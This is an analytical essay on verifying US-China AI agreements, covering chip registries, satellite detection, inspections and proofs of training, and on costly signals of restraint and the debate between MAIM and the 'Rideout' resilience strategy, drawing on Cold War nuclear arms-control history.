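| --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips are there | The weak points in power and cooling | Check serial numbers in one room or by video |
| Whether the chips trained a new model | Secret code and training data | Recheck samples on a sealed computer that both sides trust |
| How capable the model is | The model itself | Run agreed tests on site and release only the scores |
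| Whether a model has left the building | Customers' data and routes for hackers | Store sealed records and open them only in a dispute |

Coe and Vaynman's theory may overestimate how much openness can reveal about AI. In their model, a state that opens itself up enough can make its behavior completely clear, so some agreement would always work if openness did not endanger the state's security. METR's assessors had unusual access to Anthropic and still found the evidence of its research progress ambiguous. Inspectors could count the chips a laboratory used much more easily than they could judge how close it was to superintelligence.

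A neutral inspectorate might reduce the danger of spying, but each country would have to believe that the other had not recruited the inspectors as spies. That trust would be hard to establish because the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy in the 1990s.

### The "dead zone" and the cartel

Whether arms control works also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, because a state can hide a violation when the two look alike. They also asked how widely each technology is used in the military and the civilian economy, because inspectors can learn more unrelated secrets when its use is widespread.

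| | Used for a few special purposes | Used throughout the military and economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements with limited monitoring |
| **Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections are possible | Drones and cyber weapons: the "dead zone" |

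Hardly any agreements cover technologies in the dead zone. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI there and reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". A country could let nuclear inspectors into a power station without revealing much about its army, but inspectors who examined its leading AI models might learn about its weapons, spying, banking and industry.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could require special chips, separate networks or digital watermarks in military systems, and audit one another's compliance. Outsiders would have to adopt the same rules to buy advanced military AI. Vaynman and Volpe compare the cartel with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports. They argue that companies would join to win government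 contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

The cartel might help two armies understand each other's drones, but it would do much less to reduce fear of a private laboratory. A civilian model that can automate AI research is alarming even without a military watermark, and a state could leave the watermark off a secret weapon. Vaynman and Volpe also say the arrangement works only if any secret lead would be short and of limited value, and if AGI would not let the first country to build it eliminate its adversaries. A government considering a preventive attack probably doubts those conditions.

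The dead zone argument is stronger for models than for the hardware that trains them. Advanced AI chips are specialized, and few factories can make them. They are hard to classify by use, but inspectors could count them without examining every part of the economy that uses AI. That makes large collections of AI chips more like nuclear technology, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on this.

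### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state declares and looking for anything it has not declared. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train a model above a certain size. Each would list its large data centers and chips, and the other would have to check that the list was complete.

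A chip registry would record every new AI chip at the factory and track it to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the essential manufacturing machines. Vaynman and Volpe had argued that AI lacks such choke points, citing DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. Both can be right, because a government may be able to track most chips without stopping a rival from building good models. But a registry would also have to include factories in China, which requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

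A registry would miss chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Governments could also check that registered chips stay where they belong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal can travel more than 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a signal goes to the chip and back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal faster. The method is new and barely intrusive. It would miss chips that are switched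 off or can't take part, and someone who copied a chip's secret key could make another machine answer for it.

Satellites can look for data centers missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites work well for finding sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that analyzed satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can look like a hospital or supermarket from above, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

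Electricity records have similar limits and usually require help from the local power company. If a state hid its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice. Nesov estimates that about 25,000 chips were enough to train a family of leading Claude models.

Whistleblowers may reveal what satellites miss. Suppose each worker at a secret site has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 percent with 200 workers and 18 percent with 20. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

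### Checking what the chips do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspectors' visits to declared data centers as usable now, but notes that they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. A laboratory could start a forbidden training run after the inspectors left. Even during a visit, inspectors couldn't recognize forbidden training by looking at the machines.

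Power sensors could measure how hard the chips were working between visits, and inspectors would compare the total with the laboratory's declared work. But even a 5 percent error in that comparison could let a center with 100,000 H100s hide the work of 5,000. At ordinary efficiency, those 5,000 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

Network taps would give more detail by recording data as it passed between chips or left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still a schematic design, that both sides could trust to record traffic on the data center's external connection for later checks. Monitoring only that connection would be less intrusive than watching every chip, but a laboratory could do a great deal of work inside the building before any result left it.

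Proofs about training could show whether a laboratory described a training run honestly. The laboratory would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the code and data it used, and give inspectors digital fingerprints that would expose later changes. Inspectors would repeat the training for randomly chosen intervals on a secure computer to see whether they got nearly the same result. Checking 20 intervals would expose the laboratory 88 percent of the time if it had falsified 10 percent of them, but just 18 percent of the time if it had falsified only 1 percent.

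These proofs can't reveal a run the laboratory carried out elsewhere, and a laboratory might design code or data to evade a partial check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a broader review, in which inspectors would search all the code from monitored training for new methods. It finds that ways of proving which data trained a model need more research before inspectors can rely on them.

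Security features built into the chips could record their activity more completely, but each country would have to trust that the other's suppliers had not hidden a way around them. Baker and colleagues find plausible solutions to every problem they identify. But they expect states to be able to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress, so a government shouldn't rely on these tools for its safety yet.

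### Whether the warning would come in time

The IAEA bases its detection goals on how quickly a state could make a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb within about a month if the material is nearly ready to use, and within about a year if it needs much more processing. An AI agreement would similarly need to base its detection goals on how quickly a state could build a dangerous model, but nobody knows which models would be dangerous or how much computing they would need.

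The table shows how long a hidden site would need to perform different numbers of operations, assuming each H100 runs at about 40 percent of its top speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 41 weeks | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 41 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 41 weeks |

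Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to cap the number of operations used to train a model, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take years to reach the highest limit, giving other states time to find it, but could exceed the lowest over a weekend. Better algorithms create pressure for lower limits because they reduce the operations needed to train a dangerous model. If that number fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the time available to find the site would fall from 41 weeks to four.

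For declared sites, how quickly a violation is detected depends on how often inspections take place. In the earlier example of a 30-week breakout, preparing an attack took eight weeks and an independent second check took six, which left 16 weeks to detect the violation. Inspections every 13 weeks would detect it in time if they never missed anything. If the breakout took 22 weeks, only eight weeks would remain, and the same inspections would have about a 62 percent chance of catching a violation in time if it began at a random moment.

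| Method | When it could warn | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chip registry** | Possibly months ahead, when new chips go missing | Feasible with the main manufacturers; weak on older chips |
| **Location checks** | Soon after a chip moves or stops answering | New |
| **Satellites** | Often a year or more before a large site opens, but not when its use changes | In use |
| **On-site inspection** | At the next visit | Usable now |
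| **Power sensors and network taps** | Potentially within days | Not yet proven against a determined cheat |
| **Proofs about training** | After inspectors recheck part of a run | Research |
| **Whistleblowers** | At any time, or never | Usable now |

The methods that could most quickly detect a change inside a known data center are therefore among the least ready. Existing methods are better at detecting a large buildup early. That would still help, because a government that knew its rival had no large undeclared sites would have one less reason to fear the worst.

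An agreement can also give an alarmed government something to do besides attack. If a power sensor shows unexplained activity, the government can demand an inspection within the week, and a refusal would itself be a warning. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002 and did not test a bomb for almost four years, yet other governments still failed to stop it. A laboratory with a nearly finished model might need only weeks to finish it after sending inspectors home.

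The United States and China have not announced any limits on AI that inspectors could check, and their planned incident channel covers accidents. Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together on how to check such limits in Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, 2026. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and attempts to fool the monitoring equipment. The two governments could each start with one data center doing harmless work and let the other side's engineers try to cheat the sensors before either country has to rely on them.

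## Signals of restraint and protection against a first strike

Inspections need the other side's permission, and engineers haven't finished many of the tools needed to inspect AI. A worried government can still act on its own, either by giving something up to show that it isn't planning an attack or by protecting itself so well that attacking it would achieve little.

### What makes restraint believable

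Promising not to attack requires no sacrifice, so a government planning an attack would make the same promise. A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because a state with hostile plans would lose too much by doing it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. In the paper's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also carries a higher risk of war.

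Leaders often send signals that require a sacrifice in order to look determined. Looking harmless is harder, because a sacrifice alone doesn't show peaceful intent. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 15 to a hostile one, which could exploit a rival that had dropped its guard. If either state would lose 12 by sending a signal, only the hostile state gains by sending it. If the peaceful state would lose 4 and the hostile state 20, only the peaceful state gains. To look harmless, a state therefore has to give up something it would need mainly for an attack.

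Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains the end of the Cold War partly through signals of this kind. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units equipped for assault river crossings. Those units would have been much more useful for invading West Germany than for defending Soviet territory.

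### The initiatives of 1991

The best-known exchange of unilateral restraint began on September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, from overseas bases and ships. He worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal and hoped it would follow his example. Gorbachev reciprocated eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added further cuts in January 1992. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so Bush had good reason to expect a positive response.

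These pledges, called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no treaty text or inspectors. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

| Short-range weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Land forces** | Bring home and destroy all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
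| **Ships and submarines** | Stop carrying them in "normal circumstances" | Put them in storage, and later eliminate a third |
| **Aircraft** | No pledge on the bombs in Europe | Eliminate half, and store the rest if the United States reciprocated |
| **Air defense** | No pledge | Store the warheads, and later eliminate half |
| **Known result** | Withdrawal complete in 1992, destruction in 2003 | General statements, but no detailed accounting |

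The two countries moved much faster than they had on the long-range weapons treaty they signed that July, which took nine years to negotiate. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the Soviet short-range weapons on their territory to Russia by the July 1, 1992 deadline, even though the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime.

Nobody outside Russia could confirm the rest. In 1991, estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, a gap about twice the size of the whole American stockpile overseas. In 2007 a Russian general said that Russia had cut these weapons by 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defense troops and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. A rival that doesn't know the starting number can't work out from these percentages how many weapons remain. The State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had not publicly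 accounted for several types of warhead. It dropped the complaint from its compliance report for 2017, but that doesn't show that anyone had counted the warheads.

The American pledge was a rather weak signal by Kydd's test. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose, and a hostile United States could have given it up and still attacked with long-range missiles. Bush had also kept the option of putting weapons back on ships in a crisis. The exchange probably succeeded because relations were already good and both governments feared that warheads would fall into the wrong hands. Washington and Beijing trust each other much less, though they may come to share a similar fear of AI that nobody controls.

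### What restraint could look like in AI

An AI developer could pause its largest training runs, let outsiders test its models, hold a powerful model back from customers, or publish the method behind a breakthrough. These acts differ in how much they would hurt a state secretly seeking dominance and in what a rival could observe.

| Act of restraint | Would it hurt a state seeking dominance? | Could a rival see it? |
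| --- | --- | --- |
| **Public pause in training** | Yes, unless the state had a second site | It could see a large site go idle, but not work that had moved elsewhere. |
| **Outside evaluation** | Only if the evaluators could find and test every important model | It could read the results, but would have to trust the evaluators. |
| **Limit on deployment** | Very little, because its own laboratory could still use the model | It could see that no product had appeared, but not what happened inside. |
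| **Publishing a breakthrough** | Yes, because everyone else could copy it | Yes, by trying the method |

Even a very expensive pause can be weak evidence of restraint. If renting an advanced chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for three months wastes about $430 million. A government that expected AI to bring lasting dominance would pay that to reassure its rival while continuing work at a hidden site. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would probably reject voluntary halts unless they could detect and stop violations.

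Limits on deployment may even backfire. Withholding a model from the public reduces the risk of misuse, but a developer that wanted to use its best model in secret would also withhold it. A limit on what the model does inside the laboratory, such as a ban on unsupervised AI research, would address the rival's main fear, but outsiders are least able to observe that kind of limit. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in major military decisions is also hard to verify, because the victim of a cyberattack can't tell whether a person approved it.

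Outside evaluation would be more credible if the evaluators had a reason to report bad news. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American evaluator invited by an American company. Swapping evaluators would help, but each country would have to let a rival's experts examine its best models.

Publishing a breakthrough comes closest to passing Kydd's test, because it hurts a would-be monopolist more than anyone else and a rival can check that the method works. But it would also help criminals and speed up everyone's research, which would alarm a government that mainly feared losing control of AI.

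Tying hands looks unpromising here, at least in the United States. It works when the public punishes a leader for breaking a promise, but the American public might well applaud a president who abandoned a pledge to slow AI development.

### Forces that can survive an attack

The nuclear rivalry became safer partly because weapons were better protected against a first strike, which required no trust between the rivals. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that merely owning nuclear weapons would not deter an attack. Much of the American bomber force sat on a limited number of airfields, where a surprise attack might destroy it.

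To retaliate, a force had to survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses and destroy its targets despite shelters. If 80 percent of the remaining force completed each of these five steps, only about a third of the original force would succeed. A damaged AI industry would also depend on several steps, since a data center that survives an attack is useless without electricity, network connections and staff.

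Wohlstetter also cared about how a government would respond to an ambiguous warning. Bombers could take off and turn back unless they received a further order, so a false alarm would not start a war. Missile submarines, which the United States began sending on patrol in 1960, made even this precaution unnecessary. A president who knew that the submarines would survive an attack could wait to find out what had happened.

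Protection also makes the other side less likely to strike. In the earlier example of Schelling's rule, a state that halved its loss from being struck raised its own threshold for striking, *a*/*b*, from 40 to 80 percent. Suppose its rival started with the same losses, 40 from striking and 100 from being struck. The rival must now expect much heavier retaliation if it strikes. If that raises its loss from striking to 80, its threshold also rises to 80 percent, even though it has not protected itself.

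### Three ways to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI development into three approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Protect and preempt** | Make an attack likely to fail, with defenses, concealment, hardening and backups, or damage the rival's means of attack first | Money up front and slower research | The attacker can choose any weak point that remains, and preempting could start a war. |
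| **Threaten and respond** | Make an attack too expensive by threatening retaliation | Fairly little, because both countries already pay for large armed forces | The rival may doubt the threat or expect nobody to identify it. |
| **Reassure and reward** | Make peace more attractive, through openness, shared technology or deliberate vulnerability | Secrets, and perhaps part of a lead | Reputations change slowly, and either side can go back on a deal. |

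The great advantage of protection is that it doesn't depend on any promise about the future. But different targets need different protection. A wall that stops a missile doesn't stop a hacker, and neither a wall nor a firewall protects a researcher from bribery or assassination. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may refuse to sacrifice efficiency to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

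Threats can be cheaper, but a government has to make them believable. It could announce a redline, though this may encourage a rival to do everything short of crossing it. It could also place data centers near civilian populations, so that an attack would look more likely to escalate. Mueller lists this as a way to strengthen a threat, but it would also put nearby residents at risk.

Threats of retaliation work least well against covert attacks, because the victim has to work out whom to punish. Suppose a state would gain 15 from sabotage and lose 50 from retaliation. It would hold back if it was sure to be identified. With a 20 percent chance of being identified, its expected loss would be only 10, so it would still expect to gain from sabotage. The threat deters only if the chance of identification is above 30 percent.

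Mueller regards better attribution as clearly desirable, and it has few of the drawbacks of his other measures. A government that can reliably identify attackers is also less likely to punish the wrong country after an accident. But it may struggle to convince anyone else of its findings, because revealing its methods might help the next attacker hide.

Mueller suggests ways for the United States to reassure China, from joint projects between American and Chinese companies to openness about American aims. Even an international project that excluded China might calm Beijing a little if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington. He warns that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, so a single act of restraint may change few minds. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A steady exchange of technology would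 therefore reassure more than one large gift, because both countries would still have something to lose.

### Riding out the race

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles on warning that it is coming. Frelinger and Mueller borrowed the idea for their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. They argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and keep as many choices open as it can. They don't propose slowing AI down, but they reject an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage.

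The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its whole AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt its progress less. It would also develop countermeasures to the new military capabilities that AI might give a rival. Countermeasures matter because a country could keep all its data centers running and still lose a war to a rival with better drones. They are also harder to present as harmless than resilience, since a rival may not be able to tell them from preparation for an attack.

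Rideout is appealing largely because it doesn't require Washington to know how close China is to AGI. Under a MAIM policy, Washington needs that estimate before every act of sabotage, whereas backup power and spare copies of a model are useful even if the estimate is badly wrong.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises the most serious doubt about Rideout, which is that surviving the transition might only postpone defeat if a rival's AI could improve itself very quickly. The review also objects that protecting everything could slow American research in the middle of a race. The point about speed is good, but it applies to most alternatives too. A government that can't keep up with such a rival would probably also fail to notice the danger in time to attack, and resilience would at least leave it with its nuclear weapons and a working economy.

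### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

Rideout would protect AI projects that must stay open to sabotage for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that vulnerability to the one preserved by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses. A country with a perfect shield could have attacked without fearing retaliation, so each country was safer if both stayed vulnerable.

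Michael Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He attributes the nuclear peace to guaranteed retaliation, and he wants AI infrastructure that can survive an attack so that no attacker expects to escape retaliation.

Both sides have part of the history right, since the superpowers protected their missiles but limited their missile shields. The argument about AI is therefore largely about whether a data center is more like a missile submarine or a missile shield. It could be either, because the same machines may keep a country's hospitals and supply lines working after an attack or train the system its rival most fears.

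The two camps would probably judge the main design choices as follows.

| Design choice | A supporter of MAIM | A supporter of Rideout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong computer security** | Good against terrorists and thieves, but dangerous if no rival government can get in | Good, because it blocks the cheapest attacks |
| **Underground or armored buildings** | Slow and expensive to build, and likely to look like a bid for dominance | Worth the money where the loss of one site would stop everything |
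| **Hidden sites** | Dangerous, because rivals will assume the worst | Useful, because a rival can't aim at what it can't find |
| **Work spread over many sites** | Dangerous if it makes a reckless project impossible to stop | Good, because no single attack can do lasting damage |
| **Remote sites, far from cities** | Good, because sabotage would kill fewer people | Acceptable if there are backups elsewhere |

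Mueller admits, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough for MAIM. Its AI industry is large and has many spare parts, and the industry's private owners would be unlikely to leave their buildings undefended to reassure China.

Heavy protection of data centers is by itself weak evidence of hostile intent, though Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Washington is seeking dominance. She puts the chance that Washington would harden its data centers at 90 percent if it were seeking dominance, and 60 percent if it only feared hackers and missiles. News of the hardening should raise her estimate from 20 to 27 percent. The review of Rideout is right that Beijing might react more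 strongly than that, by treating protection as preparation for a breakout.

MAIM's supporters have a stronger argument about timing. Suppose China thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an American project will do it 100 units of harm. An attack would itself do China 40 units of harm and would have a 70 percent chance of stopping the project. Attacking today would prevent 49 units of expected harm, for an expected net gain of 9. If China could safely wait a year and learn the truth, it would attack only if the danger was real, for a net gain of 30. There is a 70 percent chance of that, so the expected gain from waiting is 21, and China should wait rather than attack today.

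Now suppose the United States announces that its data centers will be much harder to damage by next year, when an attack would work only 30 percent of the time. China would lose by attacking next year even if the danger was real, so waiting is worth nothing. Attacking today is still worth 9, so China now has a reason to attack, whereas before the announcement it had a reason to wait.

The same work would have been much safer a few years earlier. If China had put the danger at only 14 percent, an attack would have done it far more harm than it could prevent, with or without the new protection. Rideout is therefore safest if it starts before anyone is badly frightened and has no dramatic deadline. The United States may have lost some of that time with the progress of 2026.

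The United States could begin with measures that even a supporter of MAIM might accept, such as backup power for hospitals, better attribution of cyberattacks, and spare copies of models that companies already sell to the public. These measures would not shield a secret attempt at superintelligence. The decision is harder for a site where AI systems do most of the research on their successors. Protecting that site would alarm China most, but leaving it exposed would require the United States to trust that Chinese officials could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.
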